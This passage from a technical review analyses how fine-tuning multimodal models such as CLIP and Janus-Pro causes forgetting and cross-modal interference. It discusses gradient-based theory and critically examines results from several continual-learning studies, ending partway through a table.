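*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) defines transfer and interference by the sign of the dot product between the gradients of the new and old losses. The product is positive for transfer, because the step that lowers the new loss also lowers the old one, and negative for interference.

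The following cases reuse the numbers from the worked update. Here the matrix is a shared layer, $(0.6, 0.8)$ is the feature vector of a recording, and the step moves the recording's output towards a fixed caption embedding at $(0, 1)$. Each row shows a different photograph, whose own caption embedding is also fixed.

| Photograph's features | Its caption | Its output after the step | Score with its caption | Dot product of gradients |
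|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0.3) | 0.80 → 0.98 | Positive |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.3) | 1.00 → 1.00 | Zero |
| (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) | (1, 0.3) | 0.80 → 0.62 | Negative |
| (0.8, −0.6) | Any | (0.8, −0.6) | Unchanged | Zero |

An update can change the photograph's output even when the dot product is zero. In the second row, the photograph keeps its score with its own caption, but its output has moved, so its scores with other captions may have changed and its stored embedding is out of date. The last row, where the photograph's features are perpendicular to the recording's, is the only one with none of these changes. When the dot product is averaged over a large set of old data, it can be positive even if the update damages individual inputs.

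The same reasoning applies to models that predict the next token. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the one-step change in a token's log-probability as a product of three factors: the gradient of the new loss on the model's raw scores, the kernel that links the new input to the old one, and a matrix that turns changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. The matrix accounts for the fact that probabilities sum to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the log-probability of all the others. If a model keeps text and audio tokens in one vocabulary, a step that raises the scores of audio tokens after a text prompt would make the text tokens less likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to whole answers from vision-language models, tracing how an update on one example changes the model's confidence on another.

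### Unequal movement

New image-text pairs give both encoders a gradient, so all three terms in the expansion of the old similarities are present. They can cancel. Suppose the step turns both sets of embeddings by the same small angle $\varepsilon$ in the same direction, given by a matrix $K$ with $K^\top = -K$. With $V_{\text{old}}$ for the old caption embeddings, the captions' movement contributes $\varepsilon\,U_{\text{old}}^\top K V_{\text{old}}$ and the images' movement contributes exactly the opposite. If the captions turn by $\varepsilon_T$ and the images by $\varepsilon_I$, what remains to first order is

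$$(\varepsilon_T - \varepsilon_I)\, U_{\text{old}}^\top K V_{\text{old}}.$$

The damage depends on the difference between the encoders' rotations, not on how far each one has turned. In the earlier example on a circle, image A is at 0°, its caption is at 10° and image B is at 40°. If the images turn by 10° and the captions by 25°, caption A is then 25° from its own image and 15° from image B, so the search returns image B. Turning only the captions by 15° would give the same result.

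Nothing in contrastive training makes old images and old captions move equally. In the linear model, how an old image moves depends on how much its features overlap with those of the new images, while an old caption's movement depends on its overlap with the new captions. For example, chest X-rays look very different from holiday photographs, but their reports share many words with ordinary captions. The encoders may also differ in depth, number of weights and learning rate, so the same gradient on an embedding can move one encoder's outputs further than the other's.

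The algebra does not determine which encoder moves more. Wang, Guan and colleagues argue in *StructAlign* (2026) that in text-to-video retrieval the video encoder usually moves more, because new tasks bring unfamiliar visual content while the text encoder receives weaker supervision. They describe the updates as uneven and asynchronous, though "asynchronous" fits only loosely, since the standard procedure in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) updates both encoders at every step. Ni and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when they trained CLIP in stages. Most text embeddings turned by 20° to 30° per stage, and most image embeddings turned by more than 30°.

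### Interference as a quadratic form

The dot product of gradients can be close to zero even when an update raises the loss on old data. If a model has trained on its old data until the loss stopped falling, the gradient of that loss is close to zero, so the product is too, whatever the new data are. Moving away from the minimum still raises the loss. For example, if a caption's embedding points in exactly the same direction as its image's, turning it by 10° lowers its score by 0.015 and turning it by 20° lowers it by 0.060, so doubling the angle roughly quadruples the drop.

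Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, builds an analysis on this quadratic relationship. A fixed network turns each input into features $\phi$, and a trainable set of weights combines them into a prediction. The model fits old task A perfectly and then learns a new task, which changes the weights by $\Delta$. With a squared-error loss, the forgetting of task A is exactly

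$$\Delta L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top \Sigma_A\, \Delta, \qquad \Sigma_A = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi\,\phi^\top\big],$$

where the average is over the old data. The matrix $\Sigma_A$ records which features the old task uses and which of them tend to occur together. A weight change costs nothing if it lies entirely in directions that the old data never activate. If the two tasks need different weights in a direction that both activate, some loss is unavoidable, and a method can only choose how to divide it between them.

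For a model that reads image and text features side by side, $\Sigma_A$ divides into blocks, and so does the forgetting:

$$\Delta L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_I^\top \Sigma_I \Delta_I + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_T^\top \Sigma_T \Delta_T + \Delta_I^\top \Sigma_{IT}\, \Delta_T.$$

The first two terms are the losses from each modality alone. The third, the cross-modality term, depends on how strongly image and text features vary together in the old data. In an example with one feature per modality, each feature has a mean square of 1 and their average product is 0.8. If an update raises both weights by 0.2, the first two terms add up to 0.040 and the cross-modality term adds 0.032, for a total of 0.072. If it raises one weight by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2, the cross-modality term is −0.032 and the total is 0.008, because the two errors mostly cancel in the prediction.

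The example shows that the cross-modality block can reduce forgetting as well as increase it, so Störk oversimplifies by attributing the loss of alignment between modalities solely to that block. The block also contributes nothing when an update changes only one modality's weights, so it cannot account for the damage that audio-text training does to photo search when the image encoder stays fixed. The model adds features from both modalities, as a classifier on joined embeddings would, whereas a retrieval score multiplies one embedding by the other.

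There is also much less evidence for the multimodal part than for the rest. With fixed features, the general formula matched the measured forgetting to machine precision on 160 pairs of synthetic tasks, and its predictions correlated at 0.999 with measured forgetting on images of handwritten digits. The multimodal test used only synthetic features, averaged over 20 random seeds. Cross-modality forgetting was negligible when the modalities were unrelated and dominant when they were aligned. Störk says that a test on a real multimodal encoder is needed to make the result conclusive, and calls a proposed method for controlling the cross-modality block a conjecture.

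### Where linear and first-order arguments stop holding

CLIP rescales embeddings to length 1, so only a change of direction matters, and the gradient on the encoder's raw output $z$ has no component along $z$. With this normalisation included in the loss, one step of the worked update turns the old caption by 7° instead of 17°. The gradient also shrinks as the new caption aligns with its recording. If training continues in very small steps until they match, the old caption turns by 11° in total and scores 0.18 with the unrelated image, so the search never fails. The linear version, in which the score grows by 0.3 at every step, therefore exaggerates the damage from this one pair. Thousands of different new pairs could still move the caption much further.

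First-order predictions of forgetting are less reliable for deeper networks. Liu and colleagues treat each encoder's trainable part as a single linear map, but a deep network's features change as it trains. Störk tested how this affects predictions in small networks with all layers trainable. Predictions that used the original features correlated with actual forgetting at 0.93 to 0.95 for the shallow network, up to moderate step sizes, but at only 0.2 to 0.4 for deeper ones. Averaging the curvature of the old loss along the straight line between the old and new weights raised the correlation to 1.00. That calculation needs the final weights and some old data, so it can explain forgetting after an update but cannot predict it beforehand.

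Small errors also accumulate over many steps. Suppose the embeddings of an image and its caption point the same way, and training gradually turns both by 30° in the same direction. Their similarity is still 1, but the two first-order terms, computed from the total movements, give a drop of 0.27. The second-order term, which is negligible for a single small step, cancels this drop.

The kernel that links old and new inputs also changes during training. According to *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022), it stays nearly constant in suitably initialised, very wide networks trained with very small learning rates. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* makes the weaker assumption that the relative influence of one input on others stays fairly stable, for instance in its ranking. *CovMatch* cites work showing that fine-tuning a large pretrained model with small adjustments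 often behaves like training a linear model, which gives some reason to expect this stability. Störk's results are a reason to check it for each model, especially if the update is large.

The choice of optimiser can also reverse the sign of the interference. The formulas assume plain gradient steps, but teams often train CLIP-style models with AdamW, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient. Suppose the old loss has the gradient $(1, -2)$ and the new loss has $(3, 1)$. Their dot product is 1, so a small plain gradient step on the new loss also lowers the old loss. Adam's first step instead changes both weights by almost the same amount, as if the new gradient were proportional to $(1, 1)$. The dot product of $(1, 1)$ with the old gradient is −1, so this step raises the old loss.

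AdamW can change an encoder whose modality is absent from the batch. The optimizer keeps a running average of past gradients and shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If the training program gives it a gradient of zero for the image encoder instead of leaving that encoder out, the past gradients and the shrinkage both continue to change the encoder's weights. In *CLIP-KD*, Yang and colleagues use an initial learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. If the learning rate stayed at that value, the shrinkage alone would reduce an idle encoder's weights to 37% of their original size after 10,000 steps.

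It is less clear how often Adam's scaling changes the outcome in practice. Störk trained GPT-2 on four kinds of text in sequence and tested a rule that removes the part of an update that conflicts with an old task's gradient. Adjusting the rule for Adam's scaling did not significantly change the final loss over five seeds.

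## Evidence from models with a separate encoder for each modality

When the encoders share no weights, an update harms the alignment learned earlier by changing where one modality's embeddings lie relative to the other's. Early evidence came from retrieval scores, and later studies measured the angles between embeddings. Most detailed measurements come from small models or from versions of CLIP that OpenAI released in 2021.

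### Retrieval from old and new indexes

Wang, Herranz and van de Weijer (2021), in *Continual learning in cross-modal retrieval*, studied a simpler model than CLIP. Fixed networks turn photographs and sentences into features, and two trainable layers per modality map the features into a shared space. The loss requires each matching pair to be closer together than mismatched pairs by a set margin. In one experiment, they divided MSCOCO photographs by the objects shown into three tasks of 14,000 to 22,000 training images each, then trained the model on the tasks in sequence.

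The table gives R@10 on the first task after all training, averaged over five runs. Each search covers only that task's items.

| Training | Index | Image to text | Text to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | New | 65.7% | 69.7% |
| All together, without mismatched pairs across tasks | New | 63.8% | 68.2% |
| In sequence | New | 33.6% | 40.1% |
| In sequence | Stored after the first task | 49.8% | 59.8% |

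Sequential training never pushes a photograph from one task away from a sentence from another, because the two never appear in the same batch. The second row is a control for this difference. Removing those comparisons from joint training lowered the score by less than two points, so their absence explains little of the loss on this task.

Embedding the collection again, the usual remedy for an outdated index, made retrieval 16 to 20 points worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to unequal drift between the two encoders. For example, if image embeddings rotate by 20° and caption embeddings rotate by 20° the other way, new captions are 40° out of step with new images but only 20° out of step with stored images. If the two encoders had rotated together, the new index would have worked perfectly and the stored one would have failed.

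The paper also mentions another possible explanation: the stored embeddings may distinguish the old items better because they come from an encoder that had not yet trained on other tasks. Retrieval scores alone cannot separate this effect from unequal drift. A two-dimensional t-SNE plot of embeddings from a second dataset, Visual Genome, does show images and text in different halves after sequential training, but t-SNE distorts distances.

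They also made both modalities share their top layer, which should limit unequal drift. With new indexes, this raised average R@10 on Visual Genome by 1.4 points from image to text and had no effect from text to image. On MSCOCO, it had no effect from image to text and lowered average R@10 by a point from text to image. These results weakly support unequal drift as the main cause, though the lower layers could still drift apart.

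The advantage of the stored index also depends on the update having made the model worse on old data. In the SigLIP upgrade described earlier, the new model was better on the old data, and re-embedding the collection improved retrieval.

### A small CLIP trained in stages

Ni and colleagues measured the movement directly in a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. They trained it from scratch on MSCOCO and then on five parts of Flickr30K, one after another, with the same settings and no access to earlier data. Each part was a random selection of about 6,000 photographs. The table shows R@1 before and after the Flickr30K training, along with R@1 for a model trained on both datasets together.

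| Model | MSCOCO, image to text | MSCOCO, text to image | Flickr30K, image to text | Flickr30K, text to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After MSCOCO | 14.7% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 12.0% |
| After all five parts of Flickr30K | 6.1% | 4.7% | 20.6% | 16.1% |
| Trained on both together | 16.1% | 11.7% | 30.1% | 22.5% |

From image to text, the staged model lost 8.6 points on the old data and gained 3.7 on the new. The joint model did better on both datasets, so the loss did not come from a lack of capacity or from a conflict between the two kinds of data. Both datasets consist of everyday photographs with written captions, so even ordinary new data can do damage. The final MSCOCO scores changed little, to 6.3% and 4.7%, when Ni and colleagues divided the new photographs by predicted object class instead of at random.

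They then embedded the MSCOCO test set after each stage and measured how far each embedding had rotated. The figures below are percentages of the images or captions.

| Stage | Images, up to 25° | Images, 25–30° | Images, over 30° | Captions, up to 25° | Captions, 25–30° | Captions, over 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 23 | 72 | 30 | 46 | 24 |
| 2 | 9 | 34 | 57 | 57 | 35 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 34 | 57 | 51 | 31 | 8 |
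| 4 | 2 | 17 | 81 | 37 | 44 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 97 | 3 | 28 | 69 |
| Whole run | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 99 |

In every stage, more images than captions turned by over 30°, though the published caption figures for stage 3 add up to only 90%, probably because of a misprint. Ni and colleagues conclude that the two encoders did not rotate in sync.

The conclusion is sound, but the retrieval scores support it better than the angles do. Over the whole run, the angles in the table are almost identical for images and captions, yet retrieval on MSCOCO fell by more than half. Equal angles don't rule out movement in opposite directions, as in the example above, where images and captions each turn by 20°.

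Unequal angles show that the images and captions moved by different amounts, but in more than two dimensions a shared rotation can produce unequal angles. When a globe turns by 30°, a point on the equator moves through 30° but a point at 60° north moves through only 15°. Images and captions occupy different regions of the embedding space, so one rotation could also move them by different amounts. However, a shared rotation cannot be the full explanation, because retrieval dropped and a shared rotation would have left every search result unchanged.

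A more direct measure is the angle between an image and its own caption. Among training pairs that the model had previously retrieved correctly, this angle changed by more than 10° in 21% to 26% of cases per stage, and in 34% over the whole run. A 10° change is small compared with rotations of over 30°, but it can be enough to alter a ranking. If an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with a competing one, the angles are about 72.5° and 78.5°, so the correct caption falls behind if it moves just over 6° further from the image. The percentages don't distinguish between pairs that moved apart and pairs that moved closer.

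With Mod-X, a method from the same paper that preserves cross-modal similarities, about 90% of these angles changed by less than 5° and R@1 on MSCOCO stayed within about a point of its initial value. This intervention supports the link between the angles and retrieval.

The angles within each modality changed less. Over the whole run, 26% of image pairs and 13% of caption pairs changed their angle by more than 10°. Ni and colleagues take this as evidence that each modality's embeddings mostly rotated together, but these angles could also change little without a common rotation. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two embeddings that start 60° apart and each move 30° in unrelated random directions typically end up about 68° apart, a change of only 8°. The linear probe described earlier is better evidence that the image embeddings stayed well organised, since its accuracy fell by only two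 points.

This model is very weak by current standards. Even before the staged training, its image-to-text R@1 on MSCOCO was less than a fifth of Gemini Embedding 2's. Every training stage also used a fairly high learning rate, which may have exaggerated the rotations.

A second experiment by Ni and colleagues addresses both concerns to some extent. They started from OpenAI's pretrained CLIP and trained it on 90,000 product photographs with descriptions, again in five parts, at a learning rate 500 times lower. The embeddings of more than 70% of the MSCOCO test images still turned by over 30°, while most caption embeddings turned by less. Training on all the product data in a single stage reduced R@1 on MSCOCO and Flickr30K by more than 10 points on average, and training in five stages reduced it further. So interference also affects a large pretrained model, and a single round of ordinary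 fine-tuning is enough to cause it.

### Text that moves away from fixed images

In the experiments so far, both encoders could change. Jha, Gong and Yao (2024), in *CLAP4CLIP*, tested CoOp, which freezes CLIP's weights and learns a few vectors to replace prompt words such as "a photo of a". Learning these vectors changes the text embedding of every class name but leaves the image embeddings unchanged.

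The model learned to classify CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ten classes at a time. After each step, Jha and colleagues computed the average angle between text and image features for test photographs from the first ten classes. The angle grew as training continued. Adding a small trainable layer, called an adapter, to the text features did not prevent this.

The image embeddings were fixed, so all of the increase must have come from the text embeddings. Training on recordings and descriptions could harm photo search in the same way, even with the image encoder frozen. However, this experiment trained on more photographs with class names, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be with sound.

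An average angle between matching items can't show whether any ranking has changed, though Jha and colleagues infer from it that cross-modal retrieval gets worse. In their tests, after all ten steps, CoOp classified 70.6% of CIFAR-100 test photographs correctly, more than the 68.3% for CLIP without further training. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, CoOp scored 64.9%, below CLIP's 74.2%. These scores combine old and new classes, so on CIFAR-100, gains on recent classes may have outweighed losses on the first ones.

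### Fine-tuning and the modality gap

Fine-tuning can also push images and text apart as groups. In *Mind the Gap*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet-100 in ten tasks of ten classes each. They used class names as the text and trained with a classification loss, which raises an image's similarity to its own class name relative to the other names. The table compares average similarities on the last task with accuracy over all 100 classes.

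| Model | Similarity to own class name | Similarity to other class names | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before training | 0.316 | 0.172 | 75.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.304 | 0.058 | 72.7% |
| Fine-tuning with distillation | 0.317 | 0.172 | 75.9% |

After plain fine-tuning, the model was less accurate than if it had never trained on the new data. The similarity between images and their matching class names had hardly changed, but images had moved away from the names of other classes, which widened the modality gap. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the data having more mismatched pairs than matching ones. In a task with ten equally common classes, each name matches a tenth of the images, and the loss pushes it away from the other nine tenths. Within a task, the similarity of matching pairs rises first. Once it levels off, the similarity of mismatched pairs begins to fall.

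A wider gap does not by itself explain the lower accuracy. On the last task, the average lead of the right class over the wrong ones grew from 0.14 to 0.25, which should help with recent classes. The errors must come largely from older classes, which these averages leave out. Huang and colleagues also tried adding a loss that pulls images towards their class names. This narrowed the gap, but the model still forgot. A changed gap therefore seems to be a sign that the model has moved far from its starting point, rather than the cause of forgetting. Keeping the gap constant is also not enough for high accuracy. The model with distillation preserved the original similarities almost exactly but gained only half a point over CLIP without further training.

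The choice of loss strongly affects how well images and text stay aligned. In *Understanding Cross-Modal Contributions in Continual Vision–Language Models*, Sekeh and Wisell (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on five groups of MSCOCO images. With a classification loss alone, the average similarity between an image and its own text was 0.03 to 0.06. Adding CLIP's contrastive loss with a weight of 0.1 raised it to between 0.16 and 0.28. A classifier can separate images without keeping them near their captions, so a team that fine-tunes only for classification may lose the ability to search images by text without noticing.

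Similarities on the new data measure interference only indirectly. Huang and colleagues also tested abilities that the new data did not cover. They trained CLIP on CIFAR-100 using several continual-learning methods, then tested each resulting model on photographs of food, photographs of pets and the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Method | What it trains | Food | Pets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
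| CLIP without further training | Nothing | 85.1% | 87.6% | 64.4% |
| PROOF | Modules on the encoders' outputs | 9.8% | 22.8% | 11.2% |
| RAPF | A linear layer after the image encoder | 17.2% | 28.6% | 15.2% |
| CLAP4CLIP | Modules on the encoders' outputs | 80.8% | 74.7% | 56.0% |
| MagMax | All of CLIP, with checkpoints merged afterwards | 81.7% | 86.0% | 66.4% |

PROOF and RAPF had the largest losses, even though they leave CLIP's weights frozen. In both, every image still passes through new parts trained only on CIFAR-100. MagMax changed far more weights and lost much less, so the number of trained weights is a poor predictor of the loss.

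Huang and colleagues suggest that replay causes the loss of accuracy, because PROOF, RAPF and CLAP4CLIP all reuse stored or generated old examples and may overfit to them. The comparison can't establish this because the methods also differ in what they train and how, and CLAP4CLIP kept most of its accuracy despite using replay. A fair comparison would run each method with and without replay and repeat the food, pet and ImageNet tests.

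### The order of the datasets

A team that knows which datasets it will add may be able to choose their order. Sekeh and Wisell report that a good order can reduce total forgetting by a factor of up to 1.74. Their five groups of MSCOCO images show vehicles, animals, food, indoor objects and sports, which can be ordered in 120 ways.

For this test, they froze CLIP and trained a separate linear classifier on each group. They measured how much the loss on one group's images rose when another group's classifier replaced its own. They scored each order by adding up these increases over each pair of consecutive groups. Across three versions of CLIP, the worst order scored 1.69, 1.79 and 1.73 times as high as the best. On five groups of bird species, the ratio was only 1.16 or 1.17.

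No embedding moved in this experiment, so the result is not cross-modal interference. It concerns the replacement of one classifier by another.

Much of the ratio also comes from the way the score is defined. The score never counts forgetting of the last group, because no training follows it. Animals had the largest increases, at about 2.0 whichever group came next, while sports had increases of about 0.4. The twenty best orders all put animals last. In the published figures for one version of CLIP, the best order scores 3.12 and ends with animals, and the worst scores 5.41 and ends with sports. Leaving out an increase of about 2.0 instead of one of about 0.4 accounts for roughly 1.6 of the 2.3 points between them.

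Sekeh and Wisell also trained one classifier on the groups in sequence, again with CLIP frozen. The best order reduced the total loss of accuracy by 10% on MSCOCO and made no difference on the birds. Final accuracy on MSCOCO was low, at 21% with the best order and 17% with the worst.

The theory predicts that orders with higher cross-modal similarity between successive groups produce less forgetting. On MSCOCO the correlation had the predicted sign but was very weak, between −0.08 and −0.14, so similarity explained at most 2% of the variation between orders. On the birds the correlation had the opposite sign. When the encoder was also trainable, the forgetting scores on the birds were about 14 times as high, so results with a frozen encoder may be a poor guide to what happens when the embeddings can change. Whether a good order protects the alignment between two trainable encoders is still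 unknown.

### More than two modalities

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest test with separate encoders. They used seven datasets that pair images, video, text, sound, depth, infrared and touch in various combinations. Datasets with three modalities provide several kinds of pair. VGGSound, for example, pairs video with sound, video with text, and text with sound. The seven datasets therefore gave 11 training steps.

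The experiments started from ImageBind, LanguageBind and UniBind, three pretrained models that each embed many modalities in one space. The encoders stayed fixed, and each modality had a single trainable linear layer on top. The results below are averaged over ten runs of training without any protection against forgetting.

| Pretrained model | Classification accuracy | Classification BWT | R@10 | Retrieval BWT |
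|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 47.3% | −5.72 | 38.6% | −3.34 |
| LanguageBind | 51.9% | −15.71 | 36.0% | −10.19 |
| UniBind | 47.5% | −5.46 | 38.9% | −3.52 |

All three models forgot, and the losses were much larger than the variation between runs. For LanguageBind, the standard deviation of classification BWT was 1.22 points. The losses were avoidable, since the gradient-projection method that Liu and colleagues propose kept classification BWT close to zero on all three models and gave higher accuracy.

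The averages do not show which modality caused the damage. A layer changes only when its modality is in the training data, so a step on sound and text can disturb an old pair of images and text through the text layer, but it can't affect a pair of images and depth maps. BWT averages over both kinds of pair, which may hide large losses in some of them. The classification figures also come from only three of the seven datasets. With scores for each pair after each step, readers could trace a loss to the training that caused it.

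The small trainable part also limits the conclusions. The experiment tests the theory well because it closely matches the linear model in the derivation above, but in a model with fully trainable encoders, the features would change too. The damage might be greater, because training could disturb more weights, or smaller, because the model could learn to separate old inputs from new ones.

LanguageBind's larger losses could be due to its text anchor, its encoders or its pretraining data, since it differs from ImageBind in all three and the experiment did not vary them separately. The anchor is a plausible cause because so many of the new pairs include text, but isolating its effect would require training two otherwise identical models, one anchored on text and one on images, and updating both with the same data.

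*AlphaWiSE* (Jain, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies sound, images and text over longer training of the encoders themselves. The researchers used AudioCLIP, which adds an audio encoder to CLIP's image and text encoders. They trained it on AudioSet, a collection of ten-second YouTube clips labelled with sound events, and split its classes across eight phases. In one example of forgetting, they searched after the last phase with a guitar recording from an early phase. The model with ordinary sequential training returned the label "Rhodes piano" and a picture of a banjo.

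AlphaWiSE merges two checkpoints from such training, using one mixing coefficient for each block of weights. Jain and colleagues can fit these coefficients to a single kind of search, which creates another route for interference. If they fit them only for sound-to-text search, the loss does not depend on the image encoder, so the coefficients for that encoder's 152 blocks stay at their starting value of 0.5. The coefficients for the text encoder's 149 blocks change to suit sound, but image-to-text search uses the same text encoder, so its results can get worse. A loss that averages over several kinds of search at least takes this damage into account.

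### Measuring the effect of added audio

None of these experiments isolates the effect of adding audio to an existing image-text model. Liu and colleagues average over many kinds of pair, and Jain and colleagues include images, text and sound in every phase. Comparing CLIP's photo search with ImageBind's or AudioCLIP's would not isolate it either, because a difference could come from the encoders, the amount of training or the image data.

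A controlled test would start with two copies of one image-text checkpoint. One would train on audio recordings paired with descriptions, and the other would train for the same number of steps on more image-text data similar to its original training data. This second copy is a control, because further training can change photo search even without audio. Both copies would then run the same text queries against the same photographs, once with image embeddings recomputed after training and once with the embeddings stored before it.

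If the image encoder is frozen in the copy trained on sound, its image embeddings will match the stored ones, so any change in photo search must come from the text encoder. A third copy, trained on recordings with the image and text encoders both frozen, would serve as a check. Its photo search results should not change, so any difference would point to an error in the training or the test.

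## Evidence from models whose modalities share one transformer

In a model with separate encoders, freezing the image encoder keeps photo embeddings fixed. Freezing an encoder protects much less when images and text pass through one transformer. The transformer's weights process every token, so training the model to draw in a new style can change how it writes, even if the encoders in front of the transformer are frozen. Most shared-transformer models answer questions or generate images instead of returning search results, so researchers look for damage in their text, answers and images.

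### The same image training from two starting points

Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, measured this damage in Janus-Pro-7B by training its shared transformer with LoRA. Their code also attached adapters to the separate encoder for understanding images, but no run sent an image through that encoder, so its adapters stayed at zero and any harm had to come from the shared transformer.

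Colasurdo and colleagues chose material that the model handled badly, including Welsh Wikipedia articles and anime-style pictures, because an update that barely changes a model shows little about forgetting. They measured text ability mainly by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 14 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The original model scored 13.71 on English articles (WikiText) and 40.7 on Welsh ones.

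Their loss included a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty applied only to the type of output being trained, so training on image output did not penalize changes to text predictions, and vice versa.

A single training run from the original model did almost no visible harm. Training on 1,141 captioned anime pictures raised English perplexity from 13.71 to 13.78, well within the sampling error of 0.21. Accuracy went from 49.2% to 49.7% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 87.7% to 87.9% on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture. Scores stayed this close to the original model's at every LoRA rank from 2 to 64. In a similar run, the model's free-form English was also almost indistinguishable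 from the original model's.

Text training also did little harm to image generation. In one run, training an adapter on Welsh text cut Welsh perplexity from 40.7 to 9.6 but hardly changed the images the model generated from English prompts. It also did little to improve images generated from Welsh prompts, closing only 3% of the gap in image–prompt match between Welsh and English. Sharing weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a skill learned in one modality will be usable in another.

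The results changed when Colasurdo and colleagues trained in sequence. Each new run continued with the previous run's adapter matrices but restarted the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule. In chain A, the model learned Welsh, then the anime style, then medical abstracts. In chain B, it started with medicine and ended with Welsh. MME, in the last column, is a set of yes-or-no questions about images, scored in points.

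| After | Welsh perplexity | Medical perplexity | English perplexity | MMLU | POPE | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.71 | 48.1% | 87.5% | 1,130 |
| A1: Welsh | 9.56 | 12.07 | 12.16 | 47.7% | 87.0% | 1,131 |
| A2: anime | 4,634 | 140.2 | 229.8 | 47.2% | 87.3% | 1,119 |
| A3: medicine | 40.80 | 8.67 | 12.14 | 47.7% | 87.3% | 1,101 |
| B1: medicine | 40.77 | 8.67 | 11.87 | 48.1% | 86.8% | 1,123 |
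| B2: anime | 279,441 | 13,513 | 1,950 | 44.0% | 81.9% | 968 |
| B3: Welsh | 9.64 | 10.91 | 12.37 | 46.5% | 87.3% | 1,136 |

The benchmarks in the table use a smaller set of questions than those for single runs, so the original model's scores differ slightly.

The kind of image run that had barely changed English perplexity now raised it from 12.16 to 229.8 in chain A and from 11.87 to 1,950 in chain B. Welsh perplexity in chain A rose from 9.56 to 4,634, more than 100 times its value in the original model. When Colasurdo and colleagues gave this model the start of a sentence about the greatest scientific discovery of the twentieth century, it produced only white space, although it had still learned to draw in the anime style.

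Colasurdo and colleagues emphasise that the model lost what it had learned one run earlier, but training also damaged its other abilities. In chain B, the image run raised perplexity about 1,600-fold on the medical text the model had just learned and about 6,900-fold on Welsh, which it had not yet trained on.

The benchmark scores are harder to interpret. All three fell in chain B. Colasurdo and colleagues take this as evidence that the benchmarks respond to real damage and that their flat scores after a single run are informative. But in chain A the scores stayed flat even though the model could no longer write any English. These tests compare the probabilities of the possible answers, so they can miss a fault that makes every answer less likely. Perplexity and free-form writing are better evidence that the single runs were safe.

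### A lower learning rate and an anchor for text

Each run restarted the learning rate at 0.0001, so the collapse might have come from taking large steps too soon. Colasurdo and colleagues repeated the image run of chain A at one fifth of that rate, and Welsh perplexity still rose from 9.56 to 669. The model also learned essentially nothing of the anime style. Its pictures were 0.26 from real examples on CMMD, a distance between sets of images, compared with about 0.24 for the original model and 0.13 after the full-rate run. The text outputs therefore deteriorated before the model had gained anything measurable from the image data.

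In a second test, they returned to the full rate and added a KL penalty on text during the image run. The penalty kept the model's next-token probabilities on English WikiText passages close to those of the original model. This requires no second stored model, because switching off the adapter recovers the original. English perplexity ended at 13.53, compared with 229.8 without the penalty, and the model learned the anime style about as well, with a CMMD of 0.134 instead of 0.132.

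Welsh perplexity ended at 168.8, far better than 4,634 but still four times as high as in a model without the Welsh training. The anchor's reference was the original model, which was weak in Welsh, so the anchor could not preserve what only the adapter had learned. English perplexity also returned to the original model's level, not to the 12.16 reached after the Welsh run. The anchor text and the English test text came from different parts of the same collection, so the result does not show how well this anchor would protect other kinds of English, such as conversation or code.

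Colasurdo and colleagues blame the collapse on the objective, which leaves one kind of output unconstrained. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same objective did no harm when training started from the original model. The algebra of LoRA suggests a second factor. The adapter adds $BA$ to a weight matrix, and a further run changes this addition by

$$(B+\Delta B)(A+\Delta A) - BA = \Delta B\,A + B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,\Delta A.$$

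A new adapter starts with $B = 0$, so the middle term is zero at first. After a Welsh run, $B$ contains output directions that the model learned from text. Image training can then change $A$, which changes how strongly each input activates those directions. This is only a hypothesis. Colasurdo and colleagues note that merging each adapter into the model before the next run would help separate the effect of reusing an adapter from the effect of having already changed the weights.

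Colasurdo and colleagues tested one model and used one random seed for most runs. They repeated only the two image runs in the chains, using a different data order and adapter initialisation. The repeats gave English perplexities of 270 and 1,679, so the collapse is not an accident of a single run. Both chains have only three runs, always with images in the middle and a reused adapter, so they do not show whether a second text run would have done the same damage as the image run. The researchers also did not test whether the model still followed instructions or refused harmful requests.

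### Four models with different amounts of sharing

Wang and colleagues ran a broader comparison of Chameleon, OmniDiffusion, Janus-Pro and BAGEL. They trained each model on seven tasks in sequence, six on answering questions about images and one on captioning them. They also taught each model to draw 19 specific people or objects from 6 to 10 pictures of each, which is called personalisation. For this they used DreamBooth, which writes each new concept into the weights, applied through LoRA.

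The table shows changes on a 100-point scale. The first column is the average change on understanding tasks after personalisation. The next two give changes in Q-Align, an automatic rating of how well a picture matches its prompt, after training on the understanding tasks. The last is backward transfer among the understanding tasks.

| Model | Understanding after personalisation | Personalised pictures after understanding training | Ordinary pictures after understanding training | Backward transfer within understanding |
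|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | −3.6 | −16.5 | −5.8 | −10.4 |
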